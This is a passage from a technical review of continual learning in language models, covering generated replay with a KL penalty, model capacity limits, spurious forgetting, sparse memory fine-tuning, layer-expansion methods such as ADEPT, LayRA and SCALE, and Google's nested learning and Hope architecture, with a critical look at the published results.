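The next-token loss gives a noisier training signal than the KL penalty, though. Suppose the frozen copy gives Wolf a probability of 0.9 as governor of Pennsylvania and Shapiro 0.1, and an update has moved these to 0.6 and 0.4. The KL penalty compares the full distributions and pushes Wolf's score (the number the model converts into a probability) up by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. The next-token loss uses only the name that was sampled. Nine times in ten that name is Wolf, and his score goes up by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Otherwise it is Shapiro, and Wolf's score goes down by 0.6. The average change is also 0.9 · 0.4 − 0.1 · 0.6 = 0.3, but the individual steps vary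 a lot.

Generated replay dates back to at least 2017. *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation* (2026) mentions a method from that year that used a separate generator, and LAMOL, in which a language model writes examples of its earlier tasks. The method in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) needs a few sample exercises to prompt the model, whereas Marek and colleagues give their small models only a label for the old dataset.

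### From digit puzzles to hardware code

In the simplest experiment, a model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding while keeping only the last three digits of the sum. With ordinary training, each new task wiped out the earlier ones, but the model forgot none of them when it used generated replay. Replay is easy here because the model can write examples that look exactly like the original training data.

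The next test used ordinary text. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages, then trained it repeatedly on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Ordinary training taught it the mathematics but damaged its predictions on web text. The model forgot least when trained with the KL penalty on replay text, and text it had generated worked as well as real pretraining data. Using the next-token loss on replay text instead was only slightly worse. With LoRA, the model learned less than with ordinary training and forgot more.

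The largest experiment taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Post-training usually teaches an assistant to write answers but not users' questions, so the model may not be able to generate whole conversations for replay. The team gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text much like pretraining data, including the title of a medical trial, a passage about Cinderella and some Python code. Because Llama's training data is private, the team also tried substituting data from OLMo 3, a fully open model.

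They measured forgetting by average accuracy on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. With either kind of replay text, the KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in accuracy. The next-token loss on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay.

Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss forces the model to learn the stand-in text as well as the Verilog. Suppose Llama gives a word a probability of 0.3 in some context, but the word follows that context half the time in OLMo's data. The next-token loss raises the word's probability from the first step, before the model has forgotten anything. The KL penalty has no effect until the update changes Llama's prediction. With this penalty, the stand-in text only supplies contexts for comparing the original and updated models, so it does not have to match the original data closely.

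### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training models on random strings, which a model can predict only by memorising them. If there are 16 possible tokens, each random token carries 4 bits of information. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half lacks 1 of those bits, so it has stored the other 3. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or 3.1 megabytes.

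An earlier paper in the *Physics of Language Models* series found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter for facts such as the capital of a country, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the test on random data with its own family of models and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

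A model with 6 million parameters can hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes, assuming 2 to 4 bits per parameter. Marek and colleagues trained one such model on 100 billion tokens, or about 17,000 per parameter, which leaves at most 4/17,000, or about 0.0002 bits, for each token of training text. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter has up to 0.2 bits for each token. The first model therefore has to compress its text much more, although models don't store text token by token.

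They then trained both kinds of model on Spanish, using the KL penalty to protect English. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The one pretrained on 17,000 could improve at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two.

Lack of capacity explains this result better than the other possible cause, which is that heavily trained models are more sensitive to changes in their weights. Marek and colleagues trained small models from random weights on English and Spanish together, in various proportions, until the models stopped improving. None of them achieved a low loss on both languages, although they had never gone through an update.

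The lightly trained model had room for Spanish partly because it had learned less English, so the result does not support short pretraining. In a fairer comparison, between models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss, the larger models forgot less. When the researchers switched training from web text to mathematics, replay reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

It is hard to tell how full a released model is. Marek and colleagues judge capacity by model size and pretraining loss, without measuring the information stored. They note that some released models have trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, more than three times the ratio at which their small model reached capacity. But even a full model might not lose much of what it has stored when it learns recent news. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters holds 2 billion bits. If a new fact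 takes 50 bits, a million new facts take 50 million bits, or 2.5% of the total. A new language or a large field of knowledge would need far more.

### Faster training at the same level of forgetting

Marek and colleagues also used models with 6 million parameters to study learning rates. They pretrained the models on English at different learning rates until all reached the same loss, then trained them on Spanish to that same loss. The models forgot least when the pretraining rate was high and the rate for Spanish was low, with or without replay.

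Lowering the learning rate for Spanish helped less and less. Below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the target and brought no further benefit. With replay text in every batch, the models could train at a high rate and reach the target much sooner, with little forgetting.

### Whether stability and plasticity must conflict

Marek and colleagues argue that stability and plasticity are not inherently opposed, and that the trade-off depends on whether the training loss covers the old data and whether the model has enough capacity for the new data. The two-weight model from the opening section behaves the same way. Replay let it fit an old and a new fact together, but a third fact exceeded its capacity.

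Replay may even help a model learn new data. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that mixing in general text helped models with 150 million parameters learn up to 1.87 times as efficiently from scarce new data.

When the number of training examples is fixed, replay takes the place of new data. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on 256 medical questions. Replacing 59 of them with replay cut the largest drop on other tests from 1.6 points to 0.7, but it also cut the gain on medical questions from 1.2 points to 0.5. These figures are averages of only two runs.

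The claim also fails for changed facts, which Marek and colleagues did not test. They tested Spanish, mathematics and Verilog, which add to what the models had already learned without contradicting it. When a fact has changed, the KL penalty pulls the model toward the outdated answer, however much capacity the model has.

Kim and colleagues found a negative correlation between stability and plasticity in models' features, but they acknowledge that part of it comes from how the two are measured. Both measures use a task's score just after training, and a high score at that point automatically raises plasticity and lowers stability. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the claim than it seems.

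A more serious limitation is that most of the experiments by Marek and colleagues involved one update to a model with at most 46 million parameters. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested generated replay over 100 updates. Each update taught the model 50 or 100 questions and answers, and the model could not keep earlier examples. Before each update, the model wrote 300 replay sequences, and a frozen copy of the model supplied its full predictions as training targets.

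The models learned each new set almost perfectly. By the end, ordinary training had preserved an average of 1.2% of all the answers, and no single method, including replay, had preserved more than 8.1%. Replay worked much better when combined with a form of LoRA that merges each addition into the weights and starts a fresh one for the next task. On the three datasets, this combination raised the share of answers preserved by 16, 31 and 47 points, while the two methods' separate gains added up to 4, 8 and 14. Adding penalties on changes to predictions and to important weights brought the average to 34.9%. Every method still caused severe losses in mathematics and general knowledge.

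The test is unusually hard because the models had to memorise many unrelated answers, and by the last update only 300 replay sequences had to represent up to 9,900 earlier questions. But the test also shows a weakness of generated replay that a single update cannot reveal. The latest model generates the replay text for each round, so once it has lost a fact, that fact is missing from all later replay.

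### Whether generated text covers rare knowledge

Generated text will mostly cover common subjects, because the model samples them in proportion to their probability. If a fact appears in a share f of documents, the chance that it appears at least once in n generated documents is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fact appears in one document in a million, 100,000 generated documents have about a 10% chance of including it. Random samples of stored text have the same problem, since *Forking* (2026) notes that rare events are hard to cover in any finite sample. However, a developer can search stored text for neglected subjects and knows that it is real training data, whereas a model that writes about an obscure person may invent the details.

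*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) measured this with biographies of invented people. A model learned the birthday, university, employer and other details of 100,000 people and practised answering questions about them. It then learned to answer questions about 20,000 new people. The table shows how many questions about the original people it could still answer.

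| Protection | Correct answers about the original people |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Replay written by the model (LAMOL) | 19% |
| Replay of 20% of the old questions | 77% |

The model wrote 24,000 replay examples. The researchers removed duplicates, badly formatted examples and examples that matched no real record, which left fewer than a fifth. They estimate that nearly half of the examples were invented. LAMOL trains on the generated answers as if they were correct, so the result does not show how well a KL penalty would work. But a penalty applied to examples about invented people would still do little to protect facts about real people.

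General skills seem easier to protect than individual facts. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* tested a model on four abilities that its replay did not target. After an update, average accuracy on them fell by 4.3 points without replay, fell by 4.0 points when the model wrote replay text for one other task, and rose by 1.1 points when it wrote replay text for four other tasks. *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models* (2024) found that replay did not easily prevent models from forgetting isolated facts, though mixing in random or generic text helped.

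The experiments by Marek and colleagues could not detect forgetting of rare facts, because they measured average loss and accuracy on common multiple-choice tests. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) tries to make the generated text cover more facts by prompting the model with snippets likely to carry specific knowledge. Where some original data is public, a developer can use it alongside text the model generates, as the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes for an update of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super.

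### Erased knowledge and inaccessible knowledge

A model can still hold a fact that it gets wrong after an update. In the experiment with invented people, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. Zheng and colleagues then took checkpoints from throughout the update, trained each one briefly on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for the early checkpoints and to 96% for the last. The questions used for training did not contain the tested answers, so the knowledge must have survived. They call this apparent loss "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply knowledge to a particular kind of task.

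In classification experiments by Kim and colleagues, retraining only the output layer undid much of the forgetting, which supports the same conclusion. After plain sequential training, the remaining gap to a model trained on all tasks together was close to zero on one dataset and about 44 points on another, so how much knowledge the model keeps depends heavily on the task. A new classifier trained on the model's internal features suggested almost no forgetting, but it can compensate for damaged features, so its score may understate the loss.

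Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* how a model can start getting many facts wrong at once without having erased them. Suppose a model scores the possible home towns of someone it learned about earlier as 5 for Boston, 4 for Denver and 3 for Lyon, and the people in the new training data all come from French towns. Early in the new training, the model learns to favour French towns, which might raise Lyon's score to 7 for everyone. The model now wrongly answers Lyon for the earlier person, but it still ranks Boston above Denver, so the old information is intact.

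This general shift later makes it harder to learn which French town belongs to which new person. The network keeps the overall size of its internal signals fixed, so a large shared shift leaves less room for details about individuals. Training then reverses part of the shift, and some old answers return without replay. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact build up and cause lasting damage.

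When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across the old facts in a small model, the sudden collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also taught OLMo 2 1B new facts about either invented people or real products. Recall of its old facts fell in both cases and recovered by itself only with the invented people. A product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the general shift stayed useful for products and training did not reverse it. Removing one direction of change from each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts in both cases, but somewhat reduced recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways.

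Inaccessible knowledge eventually deteriorates. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. The model had stopped writing French well before the 100th step, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after that step. Until then, a little French training restored the language immediately, but later the model relearned it much less well.

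The learning rate affects how long this period lasts. In a model trained on an artificial grammar, cutting the rate to a tenth made the change in behaviour take about ten times as many steps, but the loss of internal representations took about a hundred times as many. Luo and colleagues explain that steps in a consistent direction move the weights in proportion to the number of steps, while random steps partly cancel out and move them only in proportion to the square root of that number. So a model trained at a lower rate until it learns the same new behaviour should keep more of its old knowledge in recoverable form. In two Qwen coding models, Luo and colleagues saw the two timescales only in some cases.

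These results suggest that if scores drop within a few hundred steps, the model has probably not run out of capacity, and a short period of training on old tasks may reverse the drop. Lost capacity and slow drift do erase knowledge, so a developer has to protect against drift during the update. Zheng and colleagues got their best result without old data by freezing the network's lower layers, which raised accuracy on the original people from 11% to 44%.

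## Confining new knowledge to selected or added parameters

Freezing the lower layers helped Zheng and colleagues' model keep old facts, because training cannot damage weights it does not change. Several newer methods extend this idea by training only weights that old knowledge hardly uses, or by adding new weights and training those. Little-used weights are hard to find, because an ordinary network uses nearly all its weights for every prediction.

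The two-weight model from the opening section shows the benefit and the drawback of confining new knowledge to added parameters. Both weights start at 1, which fits the old facts A, (1,1) → 2, and C, (0,1) → 1, but not the new fact B, (1,0) → 2. If the model gets a third weight that is added to the output only when the input is exactly (1,0), raising that weight from 0 to 1 corrects B and leaves A and C correct. But the model still gives 2 for the related input (2,0), whereas learning B through the first weight would have changed that answer to 4.

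### A large table of which each token reads a little

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a type of model in which each prediction already involves few of the weights in one layer. A layer normally has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token using all of its weights. A memory layer replaces the feed-forward network with a table. Each entry in the table has a key, which determines when the model reads it, and a value, which is what it contributes. For each token, the model computes a query, finds the 32 entries whose keys match it best and combines their values:

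output = s1·v1 + s2·v2 + … + s32·v32

The shares s1 to s32 add up to 1, and entries that match more closely get larger shares. Keys and values are ordinary trainable weights, so the table is part of the model, unlike the document stores used in retrieval.

The team started with a 22-layer design with 1.3 billion parameters and replaced the feed-forward network in layer 12 with a table of one million entries. Each entry's value consists of 1,024 numbers, so the table holds about a billion. For each token, the model makes four lookups that each read 32,768 of these numbers, while the feed-forward network would use 50 million weights.

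Training every entry that the new text reads still causes forgetting, because some of those entries help with grammar or common subjects. Lin and colleagues therefore look for entries that the new text uses much more than general text does. They borrow a formula called TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

score = (entry's share of all reads in the new batch) · ln[(N + 1)/(n + 1)]

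N is the number of background batches of general text, here 1,000, and n is the number in which the model reads the entry. An entry that the model reads in all 1,000 scores zero, however often the new text uses it. An entry that accounts for 1% of reads on the new text and is read in only 9 background batches scores 0.01 · ln(1,001/10), or about 0.046. The program trains the values of the highest-scoring entries, usually 500 per batch, and freezes everything else.

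### New facts learned and old questions lost

In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another, with each training batch containing 64 paraphrases of a single fact. The researchers measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions using F1, a measure of word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. They compared their method with full fine-tuning and LoRA on an ordinary model pretrained on the same data.

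Their method used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. They also tried SGD for the other two methods but preferred AdamW, which adapts each weight's step size and carries over momentum from earlier steps.

| Method | Optimiser | F1 on new facts | Fall in F1 on old questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | AdamW | above 0.7 | 89% |
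| Full fine-tuning | SGD | 0.65 | about 93% |
| LoRA | AdamW | above 0.7 | 71% |
| LoRA | SGD | 0.58 | about 36% |
| Sparse memory | SGD | above 0.7 | 11% |

The ordinary model started at about 0.36 on the new facts, so it learned something with every method. Sparse memory fine-tuning learned as much as the best of the other methods and forgot far less. It also forgot less when every method used AdamW, so the optimiser doesn't explain the whole difference. But the ordinary model initially scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on the old questions, so the forgetting percentages describe the loss of a fairly small amount of knowledge.

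A second test used 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, which the team expanded with Active Reading, in which a model proposes its own ways to study a document. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did better with this more varied text and matched the sparse method on the new questions, but they still forgot more.

The table alone does not prevent forgetting, since full fine-tuning of the model with the memory layer badly damaged old abilities. Training all the entries accessed for a batch taught the facts about as well as training 500 but caused more forgetting. Choosing entries by how often they were accessed for the new text, without comparing that with general background text, also caused more forgetting. The model also forgot more when the team used the trivia questions themselves as the background text, because the scores no longer identified entries needed for other subjects.

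A trained entry can help with a question only if the model reads it when answering. Lin and colleagues checked this by identifying the entries shared by all paraphrases of a fact and the question about it, usually between 100 and 500. A question about the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* had 169 shared entries, and training 25 entries was enough for a correct answer. The ranking tended to pick shared entries, often those read at the ends of names, without access to the question. The new facts therefore carry over to different wordings. The experiments don't test whether the model can combine a new fact with an old one, for example by using the name of a company's new city to work out which country it has moved to.

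They also do not fill the table, since 1,000 facts with 500 entries each would change at most 500,000 entries, or half of it. As more facts were added, new ones would increasingly have to reuse entries that hold earlier ones. The scoring does not prevent this, because the background counts stay fixed during fine-tuning and an entry that now holds a recent fact still appears little used. The high final score suggests that such reuse did little harm over 1,000 facts, but a model that learned for years would need updated counts.

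A developer also needs a model with a memory layer, which few published models have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models. In its tests on trivia and factual questions, the sparse method learned quickly with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and seriously damaged the model's performance on school mathematics. In the same paper, choosing entries by KL divergence instead of TF-IDF preserved more old knowledge when the new data gave only a weak training signal, but neither rule was best on every task.

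### Copying the layers that general ability needs least

Most base models have no table of separate entries, so developers have to work with whole layers or large parts of them. An earlier method, LLaMA Pro, inserts new layers at regular intervals and trains only those. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, argue that the position of the new layers should depend on what the existing ones do. They switch off each layer in turn and measure

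importance of a layer = loss without the layer − loss of the whole model

on a collection of general knowledge and instructions in English and Chinese. In the Qwen3 models, the early layers were the most important. ADEPT copies the layers with the lowest scores and places each copy alongside its original. It sets the copy's output weights to zero, so at first the enlarged model behaves exactly like the old one, as a model with LoRA does.

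The copies then train on the new domain, but not all at the same speed. ADEPT divides each copy into units, such as the parts of its attention and feed-forward networks, and estimates each unit's importance to general ability by multiplying weights by their gradients. The learning rate for a unit is

unit's learning rate = 2 · (1 − importance) · base learning rate

A unit with an importance of 0.8 trains at 0.4 times the base rate, and one with an importance of 0.2 trains at 1.6 times the base rate. The program recalculates these rates during training. Google's nested learning takes the idea of weights that change at different speeds much further.

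Zhang and colleagues tested ADEPT on three Qwen3 models and Llama 3 8B, training each separately on mathematics and on medicine. They report that ADEPT trained 15% of the parameters and took less than half the time of full continued pretraining. They also report gains over that method of "up to" 5.76% on general tests and 5.58% on tests of the new domain. Their full results show that these figures are average relative improvements across the four models, not the largest ones, and equal 3.7 and 3.4 percentage points. The table averages the published scores over all the models and both domains.

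| Method | General tests | Tests of the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 69.5 | 65.9 |
| Full continued pretraining | 66.0 | 67.9 |
| The same with replay | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| LoRA | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| LLaMA Pro | 68.4 | 67.7 |
| ADEPT | 69.7 | 71.3 |

ADEPT is the only method here that preserved general ability completely, and it also learned the most. But much of its advantage on the new domains comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Full continued pretraining made the two smaller Qwen models worse at GSM8K than before, while ADEPT improved them. These two comparisons account for about 40% of the total gain in points. The other two tests in the mathematics group consist of school science questions.

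ADEPT is also the only method in this section whose developers compared it with replay. Replay helped surprisingly little, perhaps partly because Qwen's training data is private and they had to replay substitute text. Marek and colleagues found that such text works well with a KL penalty but can do harm with the ordinary next-token loss. Replay's effect also varied considerably between models. On the Chinese general test, it preserved more of the Llama model's ability than ADEPT did.

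Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. Replacing the selected layers with evenly spaced ones lowered the smallest model's average medical and general score by about two points, as did giving all units the same learning rate. They report the largest drop when they trained the selected layers directly instead of copying them. But for the smallest model, the five scores in that experiment are identical to those of LoRA in the main results. Two different methods are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places on five tests, so this is probably a transcription error, and the value of adding layers is less certain than the paper suggests.

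### Adding a language when the original data is missing

People who want to add a language such as Swahili to an open-weight model usually can't access its original training data. Owodunni and Kumar (2025) designed Layer-Selective LoRA (LayRA) for this situation in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*. They rely on earlier evidence that a multilingual model's first layers process text in the input language, its middle layers use representations close to English, and its last layers convert these back to the original language. LayRA therefore trains LoRA additions in the first ten and last two layers and leaves the middle layers unchanged. It also trains the weights that convert tokens to vectors and back.

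Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili, Galician or Urdu. The table shows XCOPA scores after the Swahili update. XCOPA tests everyday reasoning with two options per question, so guessing scores 50%.

| Weights trained | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 87.0 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| All | 72.0 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| First and last layers | 83.0 | 60.2 | 66.0 |
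| LoRA in all layers | 88.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| LayRA | 87.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 |

Most of the protection against forgetting comes from LoRA, and little comes from the choice of layers. Owodunni and Kumar write that LayRA forgets considerably less than ordinary LoRA, but on the Llama model, LayRA's average score across old and new languages was higher in 7 of 11 comparisons, by at most about 1.2 points.

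The Spanish scores also point to a problem with the theory behind the method. Freezing the middle layers protects English, but Spanish depends on the same outer layers that now have to handle Swahili. Those layers are the right place to learn a language, but changing them also poses the greatest risk to other languages. Urdu did worst on the Llama model, which Owodunni and Kumar attribute to a tokenizer that breaks its script into too many pieces, a problem that choosing different layers would not fix.

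Other developers have adopted similar layer choices, but with changes that weaken the claim that selecting layers is enough. *ELO* (2026) trains only the first and last layers for a new language, but it also uses replay, mixing one part English into every nine parts of the new text. *Enemray* (2026), a model for the Arabic variety Hassaniya, reuses LayRA's choice of the first ten and last two layers, although it has 42 layers. Its post-training then changes all 42, including the weights that were protected during the language update.

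### Widening a model, and a method with a secret mechanism

A developer can also make every layer wider. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, extend each weight matrix W with three new blocks. If x is the layer's original input and u is the part that comes from the added width, the layer computes

original part of the output = W·x + P·u

added part of the output = Q·x + R·u

W stays frozen. If P is also frozen at zero, the added part can use everything the original network computes, but nothing flows back, so the original part stays unchanged. Some forgetting is still possible because the model adds the scores from both parts when it predicts the next token. Training P in some layers lets information flow both ways, which improves learning but increases forgetting. SCALE-Route combines the two approaches. For each token, it compares the predictions made with and without this connection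 and uses the connected version when they differ enough.

Lee and colleagues updated Llama 3.2 1B on Korean web text. Full training raised its average on three Korean tests from 51.2 to 57.2 but lowered its English average from 47.1 to 42.8. SCALE-Route reached 55.5 in Korean and 46.5 in English. With P frozen at zero, the Korean score was 53.1, so keeping the old network completely separate lost about two thirds of the Korean gain from full training.

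In a repeat of Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people, accuracy on the original people dropped to about 15% after 200 steps with ordinary fine-tuning and LLaMA Pro. With SCALE-Route, which adds width to the model, accuracy stayed at 100% for 4,000 steps, then declined to 36.9% by the end.

In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) claims much stronger results without replay or labels identifying the task. TFGN adds about 950 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B. It trains the whole enlarged model on prose, then freezes the original weights and trains about 470 million parameters on Python and mathematics, using a billion tokens for each stage. According to Ganguli, the added parameters make the updates for different subjects nearly perpendicular, so that they do not interfere with each other. The paper does not disclose the mechanism but offers access under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders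 cannot check this explanation.

Ganguli measures forgetting as the average relative rise in perplexity on each earlier subject since the model finished training on it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the rise was only 0.7%. But the last stage lowered perplexity on mathematics only from 17.82 to 17.71, so the model had learned very little that could have interfered with the earlier subjects. The measure also doesn't account for how good the model was before it forgot. A smaller experiment with GPT-2 Medium and six subjects shows why this matters, and the table gives its perplexity at the end of training.

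| Method | Prose | Python | Mathematics | Biomedicine | Chinese | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFGN | 27.5 | 4.94 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 3.96 |
| LoRA | 22.9 | 3.96 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 8.4 | 2.63 |

LoRA forgot about three times as much as TFGN by Ganguli's measure, yet it ended up better at every subject. Ganguli attributes TFGN's weaker learning to the first stage, which used only prose, and proposes using a mixture of subjects instead, but this remains untested. The published figures are also inconsistent, since perplexity on Chinese stays at 13.0 after the model moves on to JavaScript, while the forgetting score for Chinese is 19%.

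### Growth, repeated updates and the missing comparison with replay

A method that adds parameters may work well for one update but become impractical after many. These methods differ in how many parameters they add and how many updates their developers tried.

| Method | Parameters added | Longest sequence tried | Compared with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse memory | None after pretraining | 1,000 facts or 1,824 passages | No |
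| ADEPT | Copies of selected layers | One domain | Yes |
| LayRA | None after merging | Two languages | No |
| SCALE | Extra width in every layer | One language or one set of facts | No |
| TFGN | One fixed addition | Six subjects (three on the 8B model) | No |

At the second update, ADEPT and SCALE must either add more parameters or reuse the first set, which now holds knowledge that needs protecting. If the 15% of parameters that ADEPT trains are all new, ten updates of the same size would make the model at least two and a half times as large, and slower to run. A fixed memory table avoids this growth but eventually fills up.

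Averaging weights is one way to combine several updates without adding parameters. Owodunni and Kumar trained separate Galician and Swahili versions of Llama and took the mean of their weights. Since both versions started from the same model, this adds half of each change to the original weights. With ten languages, it would add only a tenth of each. The averaged model retained the old languages well but lost most of the new knowledge. On XStoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a story, the Swahili score rose from 55.9% to 63.7% when Swahili was the only new language, but the averaged model scored 56.5%. Training on Galician first and Swahili second gave 58.4%, and training on both together gave 62.1%.

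The lack of replay baselines is harder to excuse. Lin and colleagues reject replay as inefficient because the amount of old data keeps growing, but their method already uses a sample of general text to calculate its scores, and they could have replayed that sample for comparison. Lee and colleagues left English out of their Korean training so that replay would not blur the differences between architectures. This is reasonable for comparing architectures, but it makes full training look worse than it would in practice. Even 1% replay greatly reduced forgetting in Ibrahim and colleagues' German update. Replay is also possible when the old data is missing, since a model can generate its own replay text.

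Another reason to compare added parameters with replay is that extra layers or width increase the compute needed every time someone uses the model, whereas replay increases only training compute. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* found modest replay to be a better use of compute than a larger model, although it tested models trained at different sizes, not ones that grew during an update.

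The two approaches may work best together, as replay and fresh LoRA additions did in the 100-update test discussed earlier. Sparse memory fine-tuning would also be worth testing with replay, because replaying recent facts could protect the entries that its fixed background counts do not.

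## Google's nested learning and sleep phase

In each update described so far, a developer trains the model on new material, freezes its weights and puts it back into use, where it learns nothing lasting from what it reads. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) argue that this division between training and use is the obstacle to continual learning. They propose models in which some weights change constantly and others rarely. A later framework from an overlapping team adds a sleep phase, in which the model stops reading and moves recent knowledge into more lasting weights.

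### Learning at different speeds

Behrouz and colleagues compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. A deployed model has what it learned in pretraining and what is in its current context, but it retains nothing from that context once it ends.

"Nested Learning" describes the problem in terms of update frequency, the number of times a component changes per unit of time. An ordinary language model has components only at the two extremes. Attention responds afresh to every token, so the paper assigns it an infinite frequency. The feed-forward networks, which store much of what the model learned in pretraining, never change afterwards and have a frequency of zero. No knowledge passes from attention to the feed-forward networks while the model is in use. The paper describes pretraining as in-context learning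 with an enormous context. A continual learner would have no training time or test time, only periods when it receives information and periods when it does not.

The word "nested" refers to learning processes that run inside others. Many training programs keep a running total of past gradients, called momentum:

new momentum = old momentum + learning rate · gradient

new weights = old weights − new momentum

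Behrouz and colleagues treat momentum as a small memory of gradients inside the larger process of learning the weights. They warn that continuing pretraining without this momentum, which finished models usually lack, can affect how well a model learns new abilities.

The argument for nested learning depends on whether a model with parts that update at intermediate speeds forgets less. Describing a frozen network as a memory with zero update frequency does not make it learn.

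### Hope and its chain of memory blocks

The architecture they built to test this, Hope, has two parts. The first is a version of Titans, a Google design that, as Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) explain in *Titans + MIRAS*, updates its core memory while the model is running. This memory is a small network that learns to return a certain value when given a certain key. For each token, the model produces a key and a value, and the program changes the memory to reduce

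(memory's output for the key − value)²

Hope also generates the target values for its own updates, the size of each step, and the rate at which old contents decay.

The second part, the continuum memory system, replaces the single feed-forward network in each layer with a chain of feed-forward blocks, each with its own update interval. The program adds up a block's gradients over its interval and changes the block's weights only at the end. This limits the computing time, because few blocks change at once and the program can process the tokens within an interval in parallel.

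Suppose three blocks update every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. At token 400, the model reads a 20-token sentence saying that Marta Reis heads the Lisbon office. The first part of Hope can use this fact immediately. The fast block updates at token 1,000, and the sentence makes up 2% of the text used for that update. Its share is 0.4% for the middle block's update at token 5,000 and 0.2% for the slow block's at token 10,000. A repeated fact should therefore affect the slow block more than a fact mentioned once. But the fast block could weaken this effect, because once it predicts the name well, further mentions produce little error for the slower blocks to learn from.

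If later text overwrites the name in the fast block, a slower block may still store it. Training can then restore it to the fast block, because the slower learning process also influences the fast block's starting weights. This works only for facts that a slower block has learned and kept.

Behrouz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved catastrophic forgetting in general, because a network with limited capacity has to forget something to make room. Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), was more optimistic and said the aim was to "mitigate or even completely avoid" the problem.

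### How well Hope remembers

To test continual learning, the team converted two existing Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They initialized the memory blocks with weights from the pretrained feed-forward networks, then trained the converted models on another 15 billion tokens. They trained the comparison models in the same way but without the new structure, so the difference between them cannot be due to the extra text.

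The models then learned to sort texts into categories, including 150 types of request to a digital assistant and 77 types of bank enquiry. Hope was more accurate than the comparison models, which relied on their context. It also beat elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and a method that uses a separate external learner.

A harder test had the models read material on Manchu and then Kalamang, or the reverse, before translating from both into English. Both languages were absent from their pretraining data. The comparison model lost nearly all its gains from the material. Hope with three extra memory levels almost matched the comparison model's results from learning each language separately, while versions with fewer levels did worse. This is the most direct evidence that the chain reduces forgetting, but it concerns material the model has just read. Neither test measures whether the updates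 damage knowledge from pretraining.

The team also trained models from scratch, the largest of which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense and language tests, compared with 53.4% for a standard transformer and 56.8% for Titans, so Titans had already achieved about three quarters of the gain over the transformer. Removing the memory chain from Hope lowered its average reasoning accuracy by only 0.8 points.

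Hope was much worse than the transformer at finding exact details in a long text. In one test with several similar items hidden in 16,000 tokens, Hope scored 14.8% and the transformer scored 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so the chain of slower memories adds to attention but does not replace it.

### Moving knowledge during sleep

On 27 October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented a way for models to keep learning new facts after deployment. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) note in the underlying paper, *Language Models Need Sleep*, that a version had been public since September 2025.

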